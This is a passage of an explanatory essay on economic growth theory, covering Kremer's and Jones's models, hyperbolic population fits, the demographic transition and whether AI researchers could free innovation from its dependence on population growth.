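# Can AI-driven innovation outgrow its dependence on population growth?

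## What it means for innovation to trail population

Economic growth is the yearly rise in what an economy produces. Some of it comes from more workers and machines, and the rest from better ideas about how to use them, such as crop rotation, the steam engine and the spreadsheet. Until recently, people found all of those ideas. Because the number of people is limited, many economists have concluded that in the long run innovation can grow only about as fast as the human population allows. Artificial intelligence puts that conclusion in doubt. If machines can do research, the amount of research no longer depends on how many people are born, and innovation might permanently outgrow population. Economic growth might also exceed the rates of the industrial revolution, when Britain adopted steam power and factories between roughly 1760 and 1860.

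The meaning of "trailing" depends on the kind of economy. In a poor farming economy, ideas grow at a fixed fraction of the rate of population growth. In a modern economy, they grow at a fixed fraction of the growth rate of research effort, the work that goes into finding new ideas. Research effort can grow faster than population for a century or more.

### Growth, productivity and ideas

Growth compounds, so a doubling time is often easier to picture than a yearly rate. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so an economy growing at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, at 2% in 35 and at 10% in seven.

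Economists can't count ideas directly, so they use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. TFP growth is output growth minus the part explained by growth in labour and capital. For example, *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry, 2022) reports that British output grew by 2.85% a year between 1950 and 1973. Hours worked fell by 0.38% a year, the quality of labour rose by 0.77%, and capital grew by 4.36%. With a weight of 0.725 on labour and 0.275 on capital, these inputs account for 1.48 percentage points of annual output growth. The other 1.37 points are TFP growth.

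The practice of calculating technology as a leftover goes back to Robert Solow in 1957, as Fernald and Jones (2014) note, and this leftover, TFP, reflects more than ideas. British TFP fell by 0.77% a year between 2007 and 2016, though Britain had not lost technical knowledge. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributes two-decade declines in Italy and Spain to the misallocation of workers and capital. TFP is a decent stand-in for the stock of useful ideas over many decades, but it can mislead badly over ten years.

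Jones, a Stanford economist whose models are used in most of this debate, explains why population matters by starting from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A firm needs a million computers to raise the productivity of a million workers with computers, but the code for a spreadsheet program needs to be written only once. Income per person therefore depends on the number of machines per person but on the total stock of ideas. A bigger population can look for more ideas, and everyone can use what it finds.

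Economists write the search itself as an ideas production function:

idea growth = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Idea growth is the yearly growth rate of the stock of useful ideas, A. R is research effort, and δ is a constant for how productive research is. The exponent λ allows for duplication: if λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of discovery, because some of them pursue the same ideas. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. (Some papers use φ, which is 1 − β.) If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep ideas growing at a steady rate forever, but if β is above zero, each gain means that the next gain of the same percentage takes more research effort.

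### Trailing in a farming economy

For most of history land was the scarce thing. Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), models such an economy with output that depends on ideas A, population P and land T:

Y = A × P^α × T^(1−α)

Here α is labour's exponent, so 1 − α is land's share. The amount of land never changes, so set T to 1. Dividing by P gives income per person:

y = A × P^(α−1)

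Kremer then adds the assumption of Thomas Malthus, that population grows whenever income is above subsistence and shrinks whenever it is below. Better ploughs bring more mouths, and income ends up back where it started. Holding y at a constant subsistence level and rearranging gives A = y × P^(1−α). Because y does not change, the growth rates obey

idea growth = (1 − α) × population growth

Kremer calls one-third a generous estimate of land's share, because landlords usually took less than half of the crop from sharecroppers and even very poor economies do some work off the land. In Kremer's population table, the world had 170 million people in the year 1 and 610 million in 1700, which is growth of about 0.075% a year. A third of that is 0.025% a year, so on these figures the stock of ideas rose by only about half in seventeen centuries.

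In this equation, new ideas cause population growth. Population can grow only as fast as new techniques make room for it, but its percentage growth is higher than that of technology because a 1% improvement in technique feeds about 3% more people when land's share of output is a third. Kremer also assumed that more people have more ideas, and tested both links together on a million years of population estimates.

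Britain offers a rough check on the equation and shows when it stopped holding. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, cites models in which the pre-industrial economy could support population growth of a little under 0.5% a year without wages falling. In those models a 1% rise in population cut wages by about 0.7%, so 1 − α is 0.7, twice Kremer's figure. Ideas, and anything else that let the economy support more people, must then have been improving by about a third of a percent a year. Between 1770 and 1820 the British population grew by 1.13% a year, which under the old relationship should have cut real wages by about a quarter. Wages instead rose by about 12%, a small gain for fifty years of famous inventions but a clear break with the past.

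### Trailing in a modern economy

Once incomes rise and births no longer follow them, the land equation stops applying, and the ideas production function does the work. Suppose ideas grow at a steady rate. Then the right-hand side of the function must stay constant too, so R^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^(−β) falls. In growth rates, λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of ideas, or

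idea growth = (λ/β) × growth of research effort

If λ = 1, β = 3.1 and research effort grows by 4% a year, idea growth settles at 4 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.3% a year. At that pace the stock of ideas doubles in about 54 years, after which the same percentage improvement takes between eight and nine times as much effort as it did at the start.

The 3.1 is an estimate for the whole US economy. *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, an article on the OECD's AI site, quotes the equivalent of this figure from the 2020 published version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues. Their 2017 draft had 3.4. They measured research effort by dividing US spending on research, software and other intellectual products by the pay of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Effort measured this way has risen 23-fold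 since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth has stayed flat or fallen. Putting 4.3% into the formula gives 1.4%, close to the average TFP growth of about 1.5% that they report. This agreement doesn't test the theory, because they calculated β from the same two series.

The formula gives the rate at which growth eventually settles, which can take a long time to reach. When ideas grow faster than that rate, they get harder to find faster than research effort rises, so growth slows. Jones calculates that getting halfway from 2% growth to a settled rate of 1% takes 14 years with β at 3, 41 years with β at 1, and 203 years with β at 0.2, the estimate for computer chips. If research effort stayed at its present level, discovery would continue, but with β at 3.1 the growth rate would fall from 1.3% to half that in about 25 years.

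Research effort is the number of people multiplied by the share of them who do research. That share cannot pass 100%, so its growth must eventually end, and after that effort can grow only as fast as the population does. Long-run idea growth is then λ/β times population growth, which economists call semi-endogenous growth. With population growing at 1% a year and the values above, ideas grow at about 0.3% a year.

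Jones warns that this result applies to the world, or at least to all the countries that share ideas, and not to single nations. People often omit this warning when they quote the result. Luxembourg, for example, does not rely only on ideas from Luxembourg. Kremer makes the same point with Belgium, which was rich because it could use techniques from everywhere.

### Have ideas grown more slowly than people?

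Innovation has often not trailed population, at least in rich countries over the past century. In Broadberry's British figures, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by 0.1% a year between 1873 and 1913 while population grew by 1.0%, so innovation did trail population then. After the Second World War the order reversed. Between 1950 and 1973 TFP grew by 1.37% a year and population by 0.5%, and TFP growth stayed ahead until the financial crisis. Income per person rose by 2.4% a year in 1950–73, nearly five times as fast as population. Britain was partly borrowing American techniques in those decades, so its record is weak evidence about growth at the frontier. But US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and the US workforce has grown by only about 1% a year since 1950.

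Jones's breakdown of US growth since 1950 shows how this fits a theory in which population is the only lasting source of growth. Of the 2 percentage points a year, rising schooling supplied 0.5 and a larger share of people in work 0.2, leaving 1.3 points of TFP growth. (Jones states TFP as a gain in effective labour, which makes it look larger than in the British accounts.) About 0.3 of the 1.3 came from better use of people, largely because discrimination against women and Black Americans declined. Ideas contributed the remaining 1.0 point, of which 0.7 came from the rising share of effort going to research and 0.3 from population growth. Population growth accounts for less than a fifth of the 2 points.

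The split between 0.7 and 0.3 is less certain than it looks, because Jones calculated it from assumptions rather than measuring it. The calculation sets the ratio of idea growth to effort growth at one-third and workforce growth at 1% a year. It attributes the rest to growth in the research share, which must then have been 2% a year. With a ratio of one-half, population and the research share would each contribute 0.5 points. Either way, a large part of recent innovation came from moving more people into research, and hardly any economist in this literature disputes that.

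The same seems to be true much further back. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, simulated the world economy from 25,000 BC to the twentieth century. The number of new ideas per year rose by a factor of about 110,000. A larger population accounted for a factor of 108, the help that old ideas give to new ones for a factor of 4, and a rise in the share of resources paid to inventors for a factor of 245. Jones adjusted that share to make the simulation match the population record, so it probably includes the effects of other causes, such as science or better government. A cruder guess on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, gives a similar balance. It puts research effort today at about 1,000 times its level two thousand years ago, with a factor of 30 from more people and another 30 from a larger share of them doing research.

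Innovation today trails research effort, and it has grown faster than population because the share of people doing research kept rising. About 20 million people do research and development worldwide, according to Planned Obsolescence, which is around a quarter of one percent of humanity. If that share rose by 2% a year, it would take some 300 years to reach everybody, so the mathematical limit is a long way off. The practical limit is surely much closer, since not everyone can do research and some people have to do other work, such as growing food. Training researchers for longer does not remove this limit. In Jones's example, each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive, so giving every researcher twenty years of schooling raises the workforce's productivity by a fixed multiple, once. American schooling has levelled off since the 1990s.

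### What would count as faster than the industrial revolution?

British output per person grew slowly during the Industrial Revolution. Broadberry estimates that total output grew by 1.21% a year from the 1750s to the 1800s and by 2.08% from the 1800s to the 1850s. Most of that growth came from population. Output per person grew by 0.44% and then 0.74% a year, which is slightly slower than after the Black Death, when a smaller population had more land per person. But income now rose while population was rising too, and years of decline became rare and mild. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, estimate that trend growth in output per person was zero before the 1660s and accelerated twice afterwards. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, describes the change as gradual, with no sudden "take-off".

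Idea growth was slower still. Crafts's 2020 paper puts TFP growth at 0.6 to 0.8% a year for 1830–60, and Broadberry's accounts put it at only 0.36% for nearly the same years, partly because they count gains in workers' skills separately. Population grew by 1.34% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, so innovation trailed population during the industrial revolution.

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reproduces a chart of US income per person since 1870 against a line showing steady 2% annual growth. Income fell below the line in the Depression and rebounded with the Second World War, but the line fits well over the 150 years. According to Planned Obsolescence, world output has grown by about 3% a year in recent decades, against about 1% around 1800 and less than 0.1% in the distant past. The fastest sustained growth in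 a single large country has been close to 10% a year, in China's official statistics for the three decades after 1978. China achieved this by moving workers from farms to factories and by adopting techniques that already existed elsewhere. A country already at the frontier has no such backlog of techniques to adopt.

| What grew | Period | Rate per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
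| British output | 1750s–1800s | 1.21% | 58 years | Broadberry |
| British output | 1800s–1850s | 2.08% | 34 years | Broadberry |
| British output per person | 1750s–1800s | 0.44% | 158 years | Broadberry |
| British output per person | 1800s–1850s | 0.74% | 94 years | Broadberry |
| US output per person | past 150 years | about 2% | 35 years | Jones |
| World output | recent decades | about 3% | 23 years | Planned Obsolescence |
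| Chinese output | three decades from 1978 | close to 10% | 7 years | official statistics |
| Lower bar for a new jump | | 10% | 7 years | |
| Explosive growth | | 30% | 2.6 years | OECD.AI article |

Growth at the frontier is already faster than it was during the industrial revolution, so people who ask whether AI could take growth beyond that level usually mean a second jump. Two thresholds are useful for judging one. The lower is 10% annual growth in world output, which is three times the current rate and the pace China kept while catching up. The higher is 30%, the usual definition of explosive growth, which would make the world economy almost fourteen times larger after ten years.

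Under the modern formula, if β is 3.1 and ideas had to supply all of the growth, research effort would have to rise by about a third every year to sustain 10% annual growth, and more than double every year to sustain 30%. The fastest human population growth in Kremer's table is 2% a year, in the 1960s.

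## The case from history that growth can jump again

People have never multiplied anywhere near that fast, and the steady growth of US income over the past 150 years suggests more of the same. The historical case for another jump starts from a longer record, in which the population growth rate has risen many times over. By Kremer's figures, the population grew by less than 0.00073% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, doubling in roughly 100,000 years. The rate was 0.037% from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.073% from then until 1600, and 2% in the 1960s, so the doubling time fell from about 1,900 years to 950 and then to 35.

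Growth averaged under a tenth of a percent a year in the sixteen centuries before 1600, and a forecast made then that it would stay that slow would have failed within two hundred years. The two centuries of steady growth since 1800 are a small part of a 10,000-year record, so they are weak evidence that growth has settled at a permanent rate.

Roodman (2020) makes a theoretical argument in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Standard growth models produce steady growth only because economists assume that some input, such as population, grows at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. If people, machines, skills and technology all depend on output, growth almost always either speeds up or dies away. Population growth has not been constant either. In the US it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while growth in income per person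 held up. Jones argues that a rising share of people in research made up the difference. If Jones is right, growth in income per person was steady because two trends happened to offset each other, and it need not stay at 2%. However, Jones's theory points towards slower growth rather than a jump.

### How the loop works

The usual explanation for the long acceleration is a loop between people and ideas:

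1. People have ideas. Each person has some small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce ideas twice as fast.
2. Better seeds and ploughs spread, and the same land yields more food.
3. More food keeps more children alive, and the population grows.
4. The larger population has more ideas, and the loop runs again at a faster pace.

Kremer writes the first step as idea growth = g × P, where P is population and g is the research productivity of each person. The middle steps are the farming equation from the previous section, idea growth = (1 − α) × population growth. Putting them together gives

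population growth = g/(1 − α) × P

The growth rate is proportional to the number of people. If a world of one billion grows by 0.5% a year, a world of two billion grows by 1%, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes 1,000 years. The next takes 500, then 250, then 125, and the total never passes 2,000 years, however many doublings follow. The equation therefore gives an infinite population at a definite date. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it is one kind of super-exponential growth, in which the yearly growth rate keeps rising.

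The loop speeds up only if population grows faster than ideas get harder to find. Kremer finds that, with the fuller ideas production function, which includes β and the duplication exponent λ, population growth is proportional to P raised to the power λ − (1 − α)β. If land's share, 1 − α, is one-third and λ is 1, the loop accelerates as long as β is below 3. This is because a 1% improvement feeds about 3% more people, and the next one takes β% more effort. The modern US estimate of β, 3.1, is just high enough to prevent this acceleration. But Kremer's rough estimates of the whole exponent from the long population record lie between 0.9 and 1.4, which implies a β far below 3 unless λ is well above 1. Roodman also finds no clear trend towards ideas becoming harder to find over the very long run, even if they have become harder to find in the past fifty years.

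### What the population record shows

Kremer tested the loop by comparing the world's population with its later growth rate in 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher. There would be no such relationship if techniques improved at a pace unrelated to population. The fitted line also passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the loop requires. Population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% when Kremer gave longer periods more weight so that a few modern decades did not dominate.

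The ancient population figures are partly guesses. Those before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology, and the three before 10,000 BC come from a single article published in 1960. One database of historical population puts the uncertainty at 100% either way for 10,000 BC and 75% for the year 1. Kremer replies that random errors should hide the link between larger populations and faster growth. If the estimate for some period is too low, growth from that period to the next will look too high, and low population will seem to go with fast growth, which is the opposite of what the loop predicts. The errors in growth rates are also small in absolute terms, because Stone Age growth was close to zero by any estimate. This is a good defence of the claim that growth sped up, but it gives less support to claims about the exact shape of the curve, which depends on a few of the least reliable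 figures.

The danger of trusting the shape became plain this year. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this curve to them:

population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until 2026.87)^0.99

The formula's typical error was about 7%. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left halves, and it becomes infinite when no years are left. That date, 2026.87, is 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday, with a margin of error of five and a half years. Von Foerster and his two coauthors were electrical engineers at the University of Illinois and had no economic model. They reasoned that humans, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so greater numbers help them against nature.

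The curve had matched nearly two thousand years of data, and it did well for three more decades. It gives about 5 billion people for 1990, when there were 5.3 billion. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) dates population's fall behind the curve to about 1993. The gap then widened quickly, and for mid-2023 the formula gives 54 billion against an actual 8.06 billion. On 13 November 2026, the world had between 8.2 and 8.3 billion people. The lower figure is a US Census Bureau projection for July, reported in Tulsa Today's *Today is World Population Day* (2026), and the higher one is from the Greek news site in.gr's *Η Γη των 10 δισεκατομμυρίων πλησιάζει* (2026).

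Kremer's second test, which doesn't depend on fitting a curve, compares regions that were cut off from each other. When the ice caps melted around 10,000 BC, the sea covered the land bridges between several parts of the world, and people on each side had almost no contact until about 1500. If larger populations produce more ideas, the regions with more land, and so more people at the start, should have ended up with better technology and more people per square kilometre.

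| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.43 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | none | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians hunted and gathered. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and any means of making fire, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

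This test is better evidence than the fitted curves because it compares separate societies over the same period. But it rests on only five regions, which differed in soil, climate and native plants as well as in size. When Kremer set the strength of the loop to reproduce the density of the Old World, the equation gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. The loop also had to be about six times as strong as in the worldwide data, partly because the worldwide test assumes that ideas spread everywhere. The test therefore supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size.

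### One acceleration or a few jumps?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reads the same history differently. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) describes world output as a series of growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. A new mode begins as a tiny, fast-growing part of the old economy and eventually outgrows the rest. The May 2000 revision fits the data in two ways. One adds the modes together. The other, which Hanson prefers, blends them, using an extra parameter for each transition to set how sharp or gradual it is.

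| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Dominant from | Doubling time, blended fit | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson assumes that the next transition will divide the doubling time by about as much as an earlier one did. In the blended fit, the move from hunting to farming divided it by about 240, and the move from farming to industry by about 145. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by those numbers gives new doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Treating the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled every 34 million years, as the mode before hunting gives a third estimate of 2.1 weeks. If a mode that fast began to show in 2041, by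 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

The simple sum gives a next doubling time of anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years because it treats industrialisation as two smaller steps. Hanson's headline figure also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 announcement, Hanson gave a range of one month to four years. The May 2000 revision gave a figure in weeks, and in the abstract of the December 2000 version Hanson wrote that the data "weakly" suggest a doubling time "measured in days".

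There are good reasons to prefer the longer estimates. One of the three transitions behind the figure of weeks concerns animal brains, so that precise-looking range rests on only two economic transitions. The length of the hunting mode depends on very few population estimates, and Roodman reports that one of them seems to contain an arithmetical error. It puts the population some 750,000 years ago at half a million, but the density and land area behind it multiply to 9.65 million. When Hanson refitted both versions to data ending in 1900, the simple sum implied 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but the blended fit implied only 22-fold.

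The blended fit, which produces a future doubling time of weeks, has already overstated growth. In that fit, the farming and industrial modes contribute equally in 2020, and the formula puts growth at that point halfway between their two rates, or between 5 and 6% a year. World output would then double in about twelve and a half years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that a few separate jumps in growth fit the premodern record as well as a steady acceleration does. Garfinkel fitted a curve to population figures only up to 1700 and found that the exponent linking growth to population could lie anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5. At zero, growth does not depend on population. Foraging, farming and industrial societies also seem to have grown by different means. Foragers who moved camp could not accumulate much livestock or equipment, and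 farming economies got nearly all their energy from plants, animals and wind.

Kremer's own table gives this view some support, because its growth rates look more like two jumps than one smooth curve. The population grew from 5 million in 5000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, an average of 0.071% a year. From then to 1600 it grew by an average of 0.073% a year, although the rate rose and fell a good deal over those 6,600 years. Growth was far slower before 5000 BC and far faster after 1700.

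Victor Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, also finds separate periods in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025). He fits population with an exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BC, then a gently accelerating curve until about 1700. Population follows a steep hyperbola like von Foerster's only from then until 2000. The speed of growth quadrupled around 1693, which he attributes to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the massive use of fossil fuels.

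These objections weaken the claim that a larger population automatically makes growth accelerate. They do not rule out another jump, since on this reading growth has already jumped twice. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* asks whether, if a fundamentally new mode of growth appeared with industry, a still faster one might follow. Under steady acceleration, growth keeps rising unless something breaks the feedback loop, but if past jumps had separate causes, such as farming or coal, another jump would need a new cause. Two jumps in ten thousand years are too few to predict when a third would come, so the argument for one has to rest on what AI can do.

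### Adding chance to the curve

A weakness of all these curves is that they treat history as if it had to happen the way it did. A plague in the wrong century could have delayed every later invention. Roodman, who wrote the paper at the foundation Open Philanthropy, builds such accidents into the equation for world output, Y:

growth rate of output = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Here s is how much of its output humanity reinvests in growth, and δ is a small constant loss as skills and equipment decay. The exponent B determines how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. Growth is exponential when B is zero, but for any value above zero, the growth rate rises with output and the curve reaches infinity in finite time. In Kremer's simple loop, B is 1. Roodman's preferred estimate, from world output since 10,000 BC, is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each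 doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half.

Roodman then ran the equation forward from 2019 thousands of times with different shocks. In the median run, output becomes infinite in 2047. Extending the data back a million years moves the date to 2041, or to 2060 if the series also includes every year since 1950 instead of one year in ten. To test whether errors in the ancient figures could explain the result, Roodman cut the oldest estimates by nearly two-thirds, with smaller cuts for later dates, which moved the median year to 2050. Multiplying the oldest by 2.7 moved it to 2043. The result hardly depends on the early data, which is the best reply to the complaint that they are guesses.

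The projected date depends much more on recent data. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median date was 2031, so nineteen more years of data pushed it back by sixteen years. With an alternative set of historical output figures, also ending in 2000, the median date was 2022, which passed without the projected explosion. The hyperbola that Hanson fitted for comparison reached infinity in 2004, and the physicists Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, estimated 2052, give or take ten years.

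The equation's errors also come in runs. Output was higher than the equation predicts between 1820 and 1913, and since 1960 each observation has fallen lower in the predicted range than the one before. Such runs would be rare if the errors were random. The calculated chance that growth never explodes, about one in 10^69, therefore can't be taken literally. It assumes that the equation continues to hold, and sixty years of data suggest that it no longer does.

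Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of smooth growth suggest, not that output will become infinite, which physics forbids. Roodman thinks the economy could collapse as well as surge. In one simulation, Roodman added a stock of natural resources that production uses up. Output accelerated as before, then fell to almost nothing after the resources ran out.

### Why the acceleration stopped around 1960

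The equation began to fail around the 1960s, when population growth peaked. The line that Kremer fitted to the whole record implies that today's population of 8.2 billion should be growing by about 4.3% a year, but the actual rate is about 1%.

Kremer argues that the loop undermined itself. There is a limit to how fast people can multiply, so once ideas improved quickly enough, births could not keep up and income per person rose above subsistence. More income leads to more surviving children in a poor country but fewer births in a richer one, because parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time on children, especially as women's earnings rise, and because parents choose to educate fewer children for longer. Demographers call this change the demographic transition. Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. More output could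 still pay for a larger share of people to do research, but it no longer led to more people, which was the third step of the loop.

Some people doubt that this slowdown is permanent. In a post for Open Philanthropy, Roodman notes that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. The comparison is weak, though, because the setbacks in Kremer's data came from events such as the Black Death, the Mongol conquests and the Thirty Years' War, and population recovered afterward. Birth rates are now falling because of wealth, and more wealth does not reverse the decline.

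Yakovenko dates the end of hyperbolic growth to about 2000, when population began to fall below the curve, and predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. That peak is almost certainly too low and too early, since the population is already about that size and still growing. The Census Bureau projects 10.6 billion in 2092, and the UN projects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084. All three forecasts have population levelling off this century, which is enough to keep the old loop between population and innovation from restarting.

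Growth accelerated over ten thousand years but has been steady for the last 150. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that standard theories of innovation, together with falling birth rates, can explain both. If so, growth became steady because higher output stopped leading to more people, and so to more ideas, and it would accelerate again if something restored that feedback.

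Scott Alexander made this argument for AI in 2019 on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In the old loop, more wealth meant more food, more food meant more people, and some of those people became inventors. In a rich country, extra money can send more people to university, but it cannot reliably increase the population. If AI can do research, money can buy more researchers again. Companies could spend part of their output on computers to run AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output and pay for more computers. This loop does not need population growth, and building a computer takes much less time than raising and training a scientist.

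For illustration, Roodman gives machines, people and skills each a 0.3 share in production and natural resources 0.1. If only machines grow along with output, a 1% improvement in ideas eventually raises output, and with it research spending, by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4%. But Roodman's version of β for research measured in spending is 4.0, so the next 1% improvement takes 4% more research spending, and growth slows. If machines could do everything people do, only natural resources would be fixed. The same improvement would then raise output and research spending by 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10%, which is more than the 4% needed, so growth would speed up.

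This can happen even if people still do some of the work. With the same numbers, the loop accelerates if the work that only people can do has a share below 0.15. But the calculation assumes that plenty of machine work can fairly easily make up for a shortage of human work. If it cannot, even a small remaining human share could hold growth down.

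## The case that innovation stays tied to the number of people

Some economists expect AI to help researchers, as the microscope and the computer did, without replacing them. They think people will keep doing the work that limits discovery. If so, innovation needs ever more researchers, but births are falling. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, writes that "we are making fewer workers—and, more importantly, fewer potential innovators". The title refers to Julian Simon, an economist who argued in 1981 that human talent is the resource behind rising living standards. Kenny expects progress to slow rather than stop.

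### More researchers, but no more growth

Around 1990, Paul Romer and others built the first models in which people find new ideas through deliberate research. In these models β is zero, so doubling the number of researchers permanently doubles the growth rate.

Jones (1995) compared this prediction with the record. The number of American scientists and engineers in research had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s. If the models had been right, annual growth would have risen from 2% to more than 10%, but it showed no upward trend. Part of the increase in researchers came from a larger share of people doing research, which Jones (2002) puts at about a quarter of 1% of American workers in 1950 and more than three-quarters of 1% in 1993.

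Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, corrected the theory by setting β above zero, which makes growth semi-endogenous. A bigger research budget then makes the economy permanently richer but raises growth only temporarily. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, reach the same result in a model that also includes machines and saving, where more efficient researchers raise the level of output but not its long-run growth rate.

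Another possible explanation for flat growth is that a bigger economy has more products, so if researchers spread themselves over all of them, each product gets no more attention than before. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, report that Ang and Madsen tested this idea on 26 countries between 1870 and 2010 and found a β of about 0.02, compared with the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues found for the US. If Ang and Madsen are right, growth depends on the share of people in research rather than on their number, and a smaller population would not necessarily slow it.

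### The coming peak in population

The latest United Nations (2024) projections show the world's population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. The next edition was due this year, but budget cuts delayed it until 2027, according to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, a newsletter on international cooperation.

The peak may come much sooner. In a UN scenario with low birth rates, quoted in Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect something close to this. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), they write that humanity has probably fallen below replacement fertility, the number of births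 per woman that keeps a population stable. They studied 236 countries and found that the country's own trend points downwards in 219 and has levelled off in none.

Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that the two economists expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. They also point to 37 countries where recent births fell 9.3% short of the UN's projections. The UN's long-term record is good, though. In 1984 it forecast the date of the eight-billionth birth to within a few months.

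The number of researchers can keep rising after the population peaks, as long as a growing share of people do research. Jones, in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, mentions the prospect of "finding new Einsteins" among people in China and India and among women, whose talents the world has often wasted. But Kenny argues that each new researcher has more to learn before contributing. The inventor of the stirrup had to understand horses, leather and iron, while the Covid-19 vaccines required doctoral-level knowledge of RNA and much else. Researchers now need longer training and larger teams, and they are getting older.

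### What a shrinking population does to ideas

Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works out what would happen if the population fell by a fixed percentage, η, every year for ever. Jones uses the ideas production function but counts everyone as a possible source of ideas. The stock of ideas then rises towards a ceiling:

final stock ÷ present stock = (1 + β × g ÷ (λ × η))^(1/β)

Here g is the initial growth rate of ideas. If g and η are both 1%, λ is 1 and β is 3, the ceiling is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6 times the present stock of ideas. If λ is 0.75 and β is 2 instead, it is about 1.9 times. Income per person stops rising when ideas do, while the population keeps shrinking. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result, after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson.

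The ceiling exists because a shrinking population can do only a limited amount of research. If the population falls by 1% a year forever, the total person-years still to come equal 100 years at the present population. When λ is 1, a constant population would find as many ideas in a century as the shrinking one ever would, and would then keep finding more, though ever more slowly. So even a small population can get richer without limit if it stops shrinking. If the decline continues, income levels off even when ideas get no harder to find (β = 0), at 2.7 times its present value.

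Jones estimates that ideas would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to the ceiling if the population falls by half a percent a year. If it falls by 1% a year, the same formula gives about 50 to 75 years.

Births might recover before then. Jones cites researchers who think fertility could rise again as the status of women improves, and notes that groups with large families could become a growing share of the population. Israel's ultra-Orthodox, for example, have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. Jones also finds that good policy can restore growth if it comes early, but that even the best policy can fail if a country waits too long.

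Falling birth rates have not hurt growth so far. MIT reports that Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott compared countries, and places within the US, over seven decades. They found that lower birth rates raised output per working-age adult, because firms with fewer workers adopted labour-saving machines. This is only weak evidence against Jones, since a country with few births can use ideas from other countries, and the world's population grew throughout those decades. But it suggests that firms respond to scarce workers by automating, and they might respond to scarce researchers the same way.

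### How much innovation is left?

Hanson gives a simple estimate in Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a blog post that assumes innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. The economy doubles every D years until the population peaks, and from then on it halves every H years. Everything that the shrinking economy will ever produce equals what a growing one would produce in T years, where

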